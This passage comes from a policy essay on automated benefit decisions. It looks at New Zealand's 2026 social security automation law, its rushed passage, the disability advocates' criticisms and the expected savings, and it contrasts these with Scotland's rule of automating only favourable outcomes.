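Front-line staff also still hear from people whose payments have stopped. *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), from the New Zealand disability organisation CCS Disability Action, recounts how a man spent about a year trying to stop the ministry from sending his wife, who has dementia, automated notices about job opportunities. Staff agreed that the notices came from an automated system that was hard to interrupt. They may no longer have been to blame for a decision, but they still had to explain a process they had no power to stop.

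The other half of the rule, that whoever holds the power must answer for using it, is harder to satisfy. The Business Owner may accept remaining risks of bias, but the ministry's clients bear those risks. The ministry also approves its own Standard, although the new law lists seven topics that the Standard must cover and requires the ministry to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. CCS Disability Action's complaint that the ministry can change the Standard whenever it likes without going to Parliament is therefore slightly too strong, but consultation gives neither the Commissioner nor the Commission a veto.

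Parliament was the natural place to question the whole arrangement, but it hardly did so. The government passed the bill under urgency in late May, without a select committee or public submissions. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement that accompanied the bill, records that the Privacy Commissioner remained concerned about such a broad power. The ministry replied that its stronger safeguards reduced the risk. Its own quality panel found that part of the supporting analysis only partially met the standard because consultation had been limited.

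The expected savings raise the same doubts as in other systems. According to the disclosure statement, the wider automation package, which includes an earlier law, is expected to save NZ$158 million over five years. CCS Disability Action argues that a system designed to spend less will tend to refuse people. The government answers that it has not changed who is eligible. Both can be right, because some eligible people will miss a deadline. The ministry expects only one policy in the bill to save money, about NZ$20.5 million over five years. That policy removes a child from a carer's benefit at 18 unless the carer confirms the child is still dependent and in education. If a carer who qualifies doesn't see the letter, the family loses money without anyone having judged its case.

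Scotland took a more cautious approach. In 2023, Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* stated that the agency automated decisions only when the outcome favoured the claimant. A computer could grant the Scottish Child Payment, for example, after checking the criteria. This lets an agency save time on easy cases while a person still makes every refusal. The government bears more of the risk of error, since a faulty system would mostly pay people too much. Caseworkers would still handle the harder cases, so an adopter who set their time per file using the average from before automation would give them too little.
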